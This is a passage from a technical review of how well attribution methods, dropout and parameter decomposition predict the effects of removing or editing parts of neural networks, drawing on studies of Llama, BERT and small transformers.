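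These edits are good evidence that the coefficients identify useful components. They are weaker evidence that the coefficients predict the size of an edit's effect, because in several tests Shah and colleagues chose how many components to remove by checking accuracy on validation images.

### Fewer runs when few components matter

If only a few components affect a task, a regression can find them from far fewer runs than there are components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to attention heads. It uses the Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. In theory, finding k important heads among N takes a number of runs proportional to k log(N/k). This requires that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, since the method treats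 interactions between heads as noise.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Bair and colleagues ablated 100 random sets of these heads, with each head ablated about equally often, and measured accuracy on 100 mathematics problems for each set. Removing the five heads whose coefficients indicated the most harm from ablation lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K test by 41 percentage points on average, and accuracy on four general tests by 1 point. With 300 runs, the drop on GSM8K was 52 points. Ablating each head individually took 1,024 runs and identified five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48 points.

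The regression is better at finding the strongest heads than at ranking the rest. With 100 runs, its top five heads included on average only a third of the top five from single ablations. The disagreement mattered little because two heads caused most of the drop in accuracy, and removing those two alone lowered it by 35%.

Additivity fails badly for some other heads. Removing either of two heads in an early layer lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 81 points, so an additive forecast for removing both would be a fall of 162 points, which is impossible. Bair and colleagues excluded such "universal" heads, whose removal harms many tasks, before choosing the five.

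### Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are another way to summarise a component's effect across many sets. A component's Shapley value is the change in output when it is removed, averaged over every order in which all the components could be removed one by one. In BACKUP, the output falls by 1 when the second of the two weights is removed, whichever weight that is, so each gets −0.5. In CHAIN, where all three weights are essential, the output falls by 1 when the first is removed, so each gets −1/3. The values always add up to the effect of removing all the components.

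Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n components, so researchers estimate them from samples. One way is to ablate the components one at a time in a few hundred random orders, which takes n + 1 runs per order. Regression usually needs fewer runs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the most effective methods fit a simpler function to the sampled outputs and then calculate that function's Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP, the best-known example, fits a linear function. It weights the samples so that the coefficients would equal the true Shapley values if the sample included every subset. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to this regression, which improves the estimates, but the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of added terms.

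Choosing subsets carefully also reduces the number of runs needed. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes two common ways to do this: testing each subset together with its complement, and favouring very small and very large subsets. Both fix the sampling plan before any results come in and treat all components alike, whereas *ShapleyOG* adapts its choices as results arrive.

Shapley values are a poor basis for forecasting the effect of a small edit, although they divide credit fairly. They give equal weight to every stage of the removal, so half of the average comes from networks missing more than half of their components. Tests that mask words in a text provide evidence of this weakness. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that predictions from Shapley-based scores had an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The Lasso did much better on the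 same data.

### Recovering a sparse list of interactions

Methods for sparse recovery do include interactions, but they assume that only a short list of terms matters and try to find that list. They usually write the output as a sum of Fourier terms. Let sᵢ be 1 when component i is present and −1 when it is missing. BACKUP then becomes

y = 0.75 + 0.25sᵤ + 0.25sᵥ − 0.25sᵤsᵥ.

Every possible output table has exactly one such formula, with one coefficient for each subset of components.

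*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the large coefficients without listing all the candidates. Kang and colleagues tested it by masking words or sentences in the input, but the mathematics is the same for components. SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that each of these involves few members, usually fewer than five (low degree).

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups, and only the total for each group can be calculated from the measured outputs. If a group contains just one large coefficient, its sign flips across further runs with shifted masks, and the pattern of flips identifies the members of its set. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, like those used to repair garbled messages, so it can tolerate some noise. It then uses the coefficients it has found to help separate those in the other groups.

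With 100 features there are about 79 million sets of up to five members, and SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but 20,000 is still a lot for a large model.

ProxySPEX, the successor by Butler and colleagues, reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by adding a third assumption. The assumption is that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. Butler and colleagues checked this on masked text and images by taking each set with a large coefficient and dropping one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting sets also had large coefficients.

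ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the outputs from random masks. Each tree makes its prediction from a sequence of yes-or-no questions about which parts are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The method then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

BACKUP satisfies the hierarchy assumption even though ablating either weight alone has no effect, because a Fourier coefficient averages over masks, including some that remove the other weight. A network with ten interchangeable backups, however, violates the sparsity assumption. Its formula has 1,024 terms, and every coefficient except the constant has size 1/1,024, so no short list of terms describes the network.

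Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Working on three layers (96 heads) at a time, they measured accuracy on history questions with random heads set to zero, then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with the Lasso or with the best of 5,000 random choices. This direct test on chosen sets suggests that including interactions helps when an edit removes many heads. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

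Interactions seem to matter less for finding a few strong heads. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX 500 times on the three layers that contain the two most important mathematics heads, and ran their own method 300 times on the whole model. Removing the five heads that each method chose lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 41 points in both cases. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its developers had used 5,000 runs for three layers.

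ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the trees' errors from the same sample. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction can add noise. For interactions of up to k members among n components, the variance of the correction can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 components, or when the runs far outnumber nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, the second condition would require far more than a million runs.

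### Single weights, effect sizes and chosen sets

COAR's definition of a component allows single weights, but the tests used groups. In the vision transformer, each group was a row of 768 or 3,072 weights, and its coefficient doesn't show what any one of them does. Ordinary regression on a model with 7 billion weights would need billions of runs. If only 1,000 of those weights are important, the compressed sensing formula, k log(N/k), gives about 16,000 runs, ignoring constant factors. But the effects would have to stay roughly additive while a random sample of all the weights was ablated, and the super weights in some language models make that unlikely.

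Correlation also doesn't penalize predictions for having the wrong scale or being off by a constant. If the true changes in margin are −10, −20 and −30, predictions of −1, −2 and −3 correlate perfectly with them, yet could be badly wrong about whether the classification changes. COAR's sampling makes this problem worse. When every set in the sample has the same size, adding a constant to all the coefficients and lowering b to compensate leaves every fitted prediction unchanged. The data can therefore show which sets of that size do more harm, but not how much harm comes from removing one more component. The resulting error shifts all predictions for sets of a given size equally, so testing on one size at a time hides it. Such errors do affect R², which Kang and Butler and their colleagues report.

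Most of the accuracy figures also come from random sets, which rarely include the most damaging combinations. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, collapses only when all four of its critical neurons are masked. If each neuron is masked independently 5% of the time, all four are masked in about one set in 160,000. A sample of 100,000 sets would probably include no such set, and a formula fitted to that sample could predict the effects of new random sets well without predicting the collapse.

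## What dropout does and does not say about an edit

Dropout trains a network by switching off randomly chosen neurons at every step. The network learns to tolerate random losses of this kind, but the random ablations can miss a rare set of parts whose removal is fatal. Someone who edits the network chooses what to change, so the edit may affect such a set even if random losses rarely do.

### How dropout works

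In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. They argue that ordinary training produces neurons that help only alongside several specific others, and that these combinations often fail on new data. Dropout makes the combinations unreliable during training too, which favours neurons that are useful in many contexts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best standard network had made 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout and a cap on the size of each neuron's input weights reduced this to about 130.

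Let α be the probability of dropping a neuron. Training then works as follows.

1. For each training example, draw a mask that drops each neuron with probability α, independently of the others.
2. Set the activations of the dropped neurons to zero and divide the remaining activations by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, an activation of 9 becomes 10.
3. Run this thinned network, compute the loss and find the gradient. The gradient is zero for every weight into or out of a dropped neuron.
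4. Average the gradients over a batch of examples, adjust the weights and discard the masks.
5. After training, use the full network without a mask.

The division in step 2 keeps each neuron's average contribution the same with and without masks. Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the neurons but didn't rescale the remaining activations. Instead, they halved the neurons' output weights after training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are rescaled to match.

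DropConnect applies the mask to individual weights. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) describe the method in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*. They draw a separate mask over a layer's weights and biases for each example, and update only the weights the mask kept. For the finished network, they estimate how much each neuron's input would vary across masks, sample inputs from a matching normal distribution and average the resulting activations. They do this because averaging before a ReLU gives a different result from averaging after it. If the input varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the ReLU of the average is 0, but the average of the ReLU is about 0.4. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 800 ReLU neurons had an error rate of 1.62% with neither method, 1.28% with dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect.

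Both methods minimise an expected loss over random masks:

J(θ) = Σ P(m) L(θ, m),

where the sum runs over all masks m, and L(θ, m) is the training loss of the network with weights θ under mask m. A mask that drops k of n parts has probability P(m) = αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

### The argument from dropout to edits

Spelled out, the tempting argument has five steps:

1. Training made the average loss over random masks low.
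2. The loss is therefore also low when a particular chosen part is missing.
3. Deleting that part from the weights has the same effect as masking it.
4. Any other change to the part does no more harm than deleting it.
5. If the loss stays low, the network's behaviour stays the same.

Step 1 is true of any network that trained successfully with dropout. Each of the later steps can fail.

### A low average can hide a rare disaster

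Suppose five neurons compute the same function and any one of them is enough. If training drops each neuron independently with probability 0.1, all five are dropped together in 0.1⁵ of the masks, or one in 100,000. Even if that failure adds 10 to the loss, it raises the average loss by only 0.0001. An edit that deletes all five causes the failure on every run.

The average loss under dropout, J, sets a weak limit on the damage. Masks that drop a given set of k parts have a total probability of αᵏ. Since the loss is never negative, the average loss over those masks is at most J/αᵏ. With α = 0.1, this limit is 10J for one neuron and 100,000J for five. Those masks also drop about a tenth of the other neurons, so the limit doesn't strictly cover removing the chosen neurons alone.

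The three small networks show when dropout helps. The table shows the results of applying DropConnect with α = 0.1 to their lettered weights, with the constants fixed and a loss of (y − 1)².

| Network | Average loss over masks before training | Average loss over masks after training | Loss after the most harmful ablation of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANCELLATION | 5.56 | 0 | 0 |
| CHAIN | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1 |
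| BACKUP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

In CANCELLATION, masks often drop one weight and keep the other, so training shrinks both to zero and removing them no longer has any effect. This is the benefit Hinton and colleagues had in mind. In CHAIN, dropping any weight breaks the output. Training can't fix that, but the problem at least shows up as a high average loss.

Dropout rarely reveals BACKUP's failure, which occurs only when a mask drops both weights, as one mask in 100 does. Training can't fix the failure either, because the ReLU neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero while at least one weight is present, and neither weight receives an update when both are missing.

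Srivastava and colleagues work out what dropout does to linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. On average, dropping inputs at random is equivalent to ordinary regression with an added penalty of

α/(1 − α) × Σ wⱼ² Σ xⱼ²,

where the first sum runs over the weights and the second over the training examples. Each weight's term, wⱼ² Σ xⱼ², is the same as its saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. So in this case dropout makes the weights less important one at a time, and the penalty has no terms for pairs, because the masks drop each input independently.

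It is less clear whether dropout produces copies. Srivastava and colleagues doubt it, comparing exact copies to sending a message several times over a noisy line, which is less efficient than using an error-correcting code. But even a network that spread information as efficiently as such a code would fail, as any code does, once enough of the right pieces were missing.

Training could instead target the worst case. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006), each example's loss is the highest that deleting up to K of its inputs could cause. One experiment used 20 inputs, one much more informative than the others. As more of the test examples lost that input, a standard classifier's error rose, while the error of the classifier trained for the worst case stayed roughly constant.

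That method is practical because the classifier is linear, so the most harmful inputs to delete are those that contribute most to the right answer. In a multi-layer network, finding the most harmful set of neurons is NP-hard in general. Training can still use approximate searches. Some methods for splitting a network's weights into removable parts train with adversarial masks as well as random ones.

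### An edit is not a dropout mask

Zeroing all of a neuron's output weights has the same effect as dropping its activation, so training with dropout exposes the network to the deletion of whole neurons in the layers where dropout is used. It doesn't expose the network to the deletion of one weight while the neuron's other weights stay in place. DropConnect deletes individual weights during training, but only in the layers it masks, and only together with many other random deletions.

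In transformers, dropout differs even more from a weight edit. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that common implementations apply dropout to the numbers that each attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, with an independent mask for each token. If a number is missing for one token, later attention heads may get similar information from another token, but an edit to the weights affects every token at once. This form of dropout also never removes a whole attention head, because it acts on the block's output after the heads' contributions have merged.

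Dropout training almost never runs the network that a small edit produces. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with a dropout rate of α = 0.1, a typical mask removes about 100 neurons and the activations of the rest are 11% larger. A mask drops exactly one neuron with probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The full network is even rarer in training, and its internal statistics differ from those of the thinned networks. When Vasylenko and colleagues placed dropout just before each block's input weights, the average input to the next neurons stayed the same but its variance changed. In SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, the variance under dropout differed from the full network's by an average of 29% in the first half of the layers and 37% in the second half. A corrected form of dropout reduced these differences to 9% and 6%.

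A network can work well under conditions slightly different from those it was trained in. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average the predictions of about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the accuracy of the full network. But training with random masks doesn't by itself guarantee that a network will tolerate such differences.

Edits can also enlarge a weight or reverse its sign. With α = 0.1, a mask multiplies an activation by 0 or by 1.11, so training doesn't test the effect of multiplying one by −1 or 100. A neuron that can be removed harmlessly may still do great damage if an edit makes its output weights 100 times larger. Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which worked about as well as dropout. This noise covers more kinds of change, since it reverses an activation's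 sign about 16% of the time and more than triples it about 2% of the time, but the changes are still random and independent.

### The same average accuracy can hide a lost ability

An edit can remove a particular ability while barely changing the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied an AlexNet image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Zeroing the weights and bias of one filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each kind of place makes up 1/365 of the test, so a 23-point loss on one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

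Zhou and colleagues then chose filters one at a time to lower accuracy on a single kind of place as much as possible. Removing five filters lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing as many random filters made almost no difference. Training had not used dropout in this layer, but the contrast shows that testing random removals may reveal little about the effects of chosen ones.

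Retraining the network with half of this layer's filters dropped in each batch spread information about each kind of place across the filters. Removing any one filter then did much less damage to recognition of the kind of place it affected most. But overall accuracy was 2% lower, and single filters in the layer below became more important than before, so dropout in one layer can make another more vulnerable to losing a single filter. The comparison covered only single filters, so it doesn't show whether the spread-out information still depended on small groups of filters.

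### Removing more than the trained fraction

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when an ablation removes more neurons than dropout did. They expected a network that memorises its examples to develop only as many copies as the dropout fraction requires, because extra copies would barely lower the training loss.

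Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and dropout probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, and others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. After training, they set more and more activations to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. They used training images because no network can predict random labels for new images.

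All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing neurons reached the dropout fraction used in training. Soon after, accuracy fell in the networks trained on random labels. The networks trained on true labels lost much less accuracy, and about the same amount whichever dropout fraction they had trained with. Their robustness beyond the trained fraction therefore seems to have come more from regularities in the data than from the amount of dropout.

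The results fit the copying explanation, but Morcos and colleagues didn't look for the copies. They also removed neurons in random order, so a network that tolerates losing 10% of its 4,096 neurons has tolerated losing about 410 random ones. That doesn't rule out a particular set of five neurons whose removal would break the network.

### Dropout in language models

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compares language models trained with and without dropout. The models were Pythia, at 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, and BERT, which fills in missing words. Each saw its training text only once. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, Pythia also scored higher on a grammar test, and BERT answered questions better after further training. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse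 than not using it at all.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts in BERT. Within each type of relation, they shuffled the answers, much as if every country received another country's capital, and tested whether the edited model gave the new answers to differently worded prompts. They used two methods:

- MEND trains a small network to turn a gradient into a change to the weights. Given enough pretraining, its edits succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout.
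- ReFT leaves the weights alone and alters the model's activations during each run. Its success rate did not differ significantly between the two models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. If so, the redundancy that protects a model from random damage would also make an edit less likely to work everywhere. But they tested only whether the edits succeeded and did not search for the copies. The model without dropout was also better at its original task, which could explain some of the difference in edit success.

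Most current large language models whose training is public don't use dropout, so the argument doesn't apply to them. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used it with a probability of 0.1, but the reports on Llama don't mention it. Raschka writes in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that most models after GPT-2 have left it out, probably because they usually train on each piece of text only once, so there is little risk of overfitting.

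Dropout is still used where training repeats its data. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), models with 130 million weights went through their data ten times with a dropout probability of 0.1 in attention, while models with 350 million weights made a single pass without dropout. Liu and colleagues likewise kept dropout on when they trained BERT further for two or three passes over small datasets.

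It may also return for other reasons. Vasylenko and colleagues trained SmolLM3 further with dropout on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The model could then find a hidden item in texts 64 times as long. Dropout also helped Mamba2, a language model with a different design, handle longer texts.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect models to train repeatedly on the same text, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Overfitting would then matter again. They study two remedies, strongly penalizing large weights and randomly masking input tokens, but neither removes part of the network during training.

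Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, so a model trained without dropout isn't necessarily fragile. Knowing whether a model was trained with dropout therefore doesn't replace testing an edit.

### What dropout does predict

Training with dropout lets one predict the average damage from removing neurons at random, in the same way and amount as in training. If training dropped 10% of the neurons in certain layers, the training loss with masks measures the average loss when a random 10% of those neurons are missing. For new data, one can estimate this average by running the network under many dropout masks, with the same rescaling. The results of Morcos and colleagues suggest that smaller random removals will usually be safe too.

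The same runs show how much the damage varies from mask to mask. If none of 300 random masks causes a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such masks would. This helps predict the effect of random faults, but 300 masks would almost certainly miss a set of five neurons whose removal together would break the network.

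## Describing a network in parts that can be removed predictably

So far, the parts to remove have been weights, neurons, filters and attention heads, which come from the network's design. Engineers chose these parts because they make a network easy to train and run, not because each does a separate job. If researchers could rewrite a network as parts that each did one thing, they could use what a part did and when it was active to predict the effect of removing it. They have looked for such parts in the connections between interpretable features, in simple matrices that add up to the network's weights, and in networks trained to have very few nonzero weights.

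### Why one weight rarely has one job

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from any given input.

Suppose a network has only two numbers to store three features, A, B and C. It can represent each feature as a pair of numbers. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's pair, entry by entry, and adds the products.

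| Feature present | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the readings are right whenever only one feature is present. When A and B are both present, their pairs add up, so each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Deleting the first number removes A and lowers the readings for B and C to 0.75. Any later weight that multiplies the first number acts on all three features, so its role depends on the input.

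Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this kind of sharing in a language model. They trained a small transformer on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers had 8,192 neurons and kept only the eight most active for each token. These neurons were fairly easy to describe. Given only a short description of a neuron, another language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated it, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

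The researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 ordinary neurons, but each ordinary neuron combined parts of about 150 sparse ones. The four strongest influences on one ordinary neuron were unrelated: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". An ordinary neuron's weights likewise resembled a weighted average of the weights of its sparse neurons.

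If these numbers also hold for edits, removing one sparse neuron's function from the ordinary layer would mean changing about 20 neurons, each of which has many other functions. But the correspondence is based only on which neurons are active together, and these can differ from the neurons the output depends on.

### Virtual weights

Researchers can work around superposition by listing a network's connections between features instead of between neurons. They call the direct effect of one feature on another a virtual weight, and compute it as the dot product of the direction that the first feature writes to the residual stream and the direction that the second one reads. The readings in the table above are virtual weights. The 1s connect each feature to its own reader, while the −0.5s connect it to the other two readers and exist only because three features share two numbers.

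In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such by-products in a real transformer. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model, trained at Anthropic, has one layer and 2.9 million weights. It has no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They rewrote it as 331 million virtual weights between input tokens, positions in the text, features and output logits.

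To obtain the features, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the MLP while keeping few of its units active at a time. The rewritten model matches the original once they add a correction for the transcoder's errors. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes toy cases in which a transcoder computes its output differently from the layer it imitates. But this problem doesn't affect virtual weights that run straight from an input token to an output logit, and Turner and colleagues found a clear case of interference among those weights.

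In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues measured two things to find out whether such a connection matters.

Effectiveness is the size of a virtual weight's effect on the outputs, whether good or bad. For a virtual weight w that acts directly on one token's logit, it is

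½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. This estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the virtual weight. It has the same form as the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, with the average as the curvature. A large virtual weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s = 1, a virtual weight of 4 on a token whose probability is one in a million scores 0.000008. A virtual weight of 1 on a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.1, which is more than 10,000 times as much.

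Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the virtual weight, so a negative value means that the connection does harm. For the same kind of connection, removal changes the loss on one token by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the target is the token that comes next.

When w is positive, the logarithm is negative. Since "utions" never comes right after "IN", removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" lowers the loss every time "IN" appears in the training text. The connection does little harm because it is only about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections from "IN", which lead to plausible endings in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second.

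Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss on new text by only 0.01 nats, or about 1% in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. The 70% included about 230 million virtual weights, all removed together, so they can't be important backups for one another, as u and v are in BACKUP, though the effects of some could still cancel out.

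Cancellation does occur in this model. One feature responds to line breaks in code. It receives input from position in the text through one set of virtual weights and also through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so position gives the feature a nearly constant input. The largest positive weights in the first set come from positions, so someone who read only that set would expect position to be the feature's main trigger.

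The rewritten model is also complex. About 48% of a random sample of its virtual weights were helpful on average, which would leave well over 100 million to interpret. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of weights in the original model, made the predictions much worse. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much and think the next step is to find better units than these tokens and features.

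A more basic drawback of virtual weights for model editing is that removing one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights. In the three-feature example, the features pass through two numbers, so some combination of the table's rows must cancel out. Here, the three rows add up to zero. If one −0.5 becomes 0 and everything else stays the same, no combination of the rows cancels any more, so no choice of stored weights can produce that table.

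In Turner and colleagues' model, changing the numbers with which "IN" enters the residual stream could remove its connection to "utions". But the same change would alter the connections from "IN" to every output whose direction overlaps with that of "utions". Someone could instead run the rewritten model itself, where any virtual weight can be set to zero, but it has more than 100 times as many numbers as the original.

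### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts, so subtracting a part is an ordinary weight edit. An early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, introduced parts that add up to the full set of weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used simpler parts and tested them by removing random amounts of each. Researchers applied these methods mostly to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole small language model with a method called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

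VPD works as follows.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder. A rank-one piece is a table made by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. It reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
2. Train a second network to look at the model's activations and give each piece an importance score g, between 0 and 1, for every token. A score of 1 means that the piece must stay for that token, and 0 means that it should be removable. The remainder always scores 0.
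3. Multiply each piece by a mask value m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole for any r, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink to any fraction of itself.
4. Choose the values of r in two ways. Random masks draw them evenly between 0 and 1. Adversarial masks come from a search that follows the gradient towards the values that change the output most.
5. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from the original outputs. Adjust the pieces and the scores to reduce it under both kinds of mask, with penalties for high scores, for pieces that many tokens need and for a large remainder.

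VPD's masks test different combinations of removals because a weaker test would accept meaningless pieces. If the output only had to be right when all the low-scoring pieces were removed together, someone could invent a separate piece for every training text, score it 1 on that text and 0 on the others, and reproduce every output without learning anything about the network. The masks add back random or chosen amounts of the low-scoring pieces, so the invented pieces would interfere with one another.

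The same requirement means VPD must score both weights as important in CANCELLATION, where removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. In BACKUP, it can score either u or v as removable, but not both, because a mask could then remove them together. So a low score means only that a piece can be removed while the high-scoring pieces stay.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed per token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 with only the pieces that scored above zero, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The method takes a lot of compute for a model of this size. Judging by its dimensions, the network that produces the scores has about 540 million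 weights, eight times as many as the model itself.

### Random masks and chosen masks

Training with random masks alone did not produce pieces that could be removed reliably. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversary could then choose masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. When thousands of pieces each keep a random fraction of their size, the average fraction is always close to one half, so training almost never tests removing nearly all the unimportant pieces at once, a weakness that resembles one in dropout. In a comparison with otherwise identical settings, adversarial training helped most when little of the unimportant pieces remained.

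A search for harmful masks can fail even when one exists. Suppose a larger version of BACKUP has ten pieces that all score 0, and the output is right as long as their remaining fractions r add up to at least 1. A random mask breaks that condition about once in 3.6 million draws (one in 10 factorial), but setting every r to 0 always breaks it. A gradient-based adversary could miss this mask too, because the output doesn't change while the fractions add up to more than 1.

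In VPD's case, longer searches did find harmful masks.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

These masks could shrink a piece only as far as its score allowed. The search also had to use the same r for a piece across all 128 texts in a batch, so it couldn't tailor the damage to one text. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would have a divergence from the original model's probabilities of at most 10.8, measured in the usual direction. At 320 steps the masked model was therefore giving high probability to wrong tokens. An adversary can break the model by choosing how much to remove of each piece in some sets that VPD treats as unimportant for those texts.

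Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Superposition means that inactive pieces still add a little noise. If 10,000 inactive pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some number in the network, their total is usually within about 1 of zero, because most of the noise cancels. An adversary that removes every negative contribution leaves a total of about 50. This could ruin the output even though none of the pieces was doing anything useful.

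They suggest asking instead whether a realistic edit is likely to involve one of the harmful combinations. They give the example of an edit that removes the pieces needed for biology but not for other subjects. Someone making this edit would choose the pieces for their role in biology, not for the sign of their noise on an unrelated text, so the edit would probably not affect other subjects. This argument is reasonable when people choose edits by what the pieces do, but it is less reassuring when an optimiser chooses the edit, because the optimiser may exploit the same combinations as the adversary.

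### What the pieces predict

The scores predict where an edit will matter. Subtracting a piece from the weights should have little effect on the model's output at tokens where the piece's score is 0, as long as the other pieces stay, and may have a large effect where its score is high. The scores don't predict what the model will do instead, so researchers also have to find out what the piece reads and writes. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for several pieces and rewrote one by hand to change how the model completes emoticons.

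Their study of closing brackets provides a small test of whether pieces have separate effects. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one feed-forward piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The two separate falls in probability add up to more than the original probability, so they can't be added directly. Adding the falls in log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) instead predicts a probability of 0.048, close to the measured result. This is only one pair on one prompt, but as in CANCELLATION, two removals interact on one measure and hardly at all on another. Probability also shifted to other closing symbols, such as ")", as would be expected if the pieces help select the right kind of bracket.

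When the researchers searched for the pieces behind the same prediction and removed everything else completely, they found a smaller set of 14 pieces that was enough to predict ">". But this set failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of the other pieces to put back. A set can be sufficient on its own and still poorly describe what happens in the full model, where the other pieces are present.

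The pieces can also span several of the network's built-in components, such as attention heads. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most pieces of the matrices that determine where heads attend had some weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. Removing one such piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others made little difference. Ablating a whole head would remove only part of several of these functions and leave the rest in the other heads.

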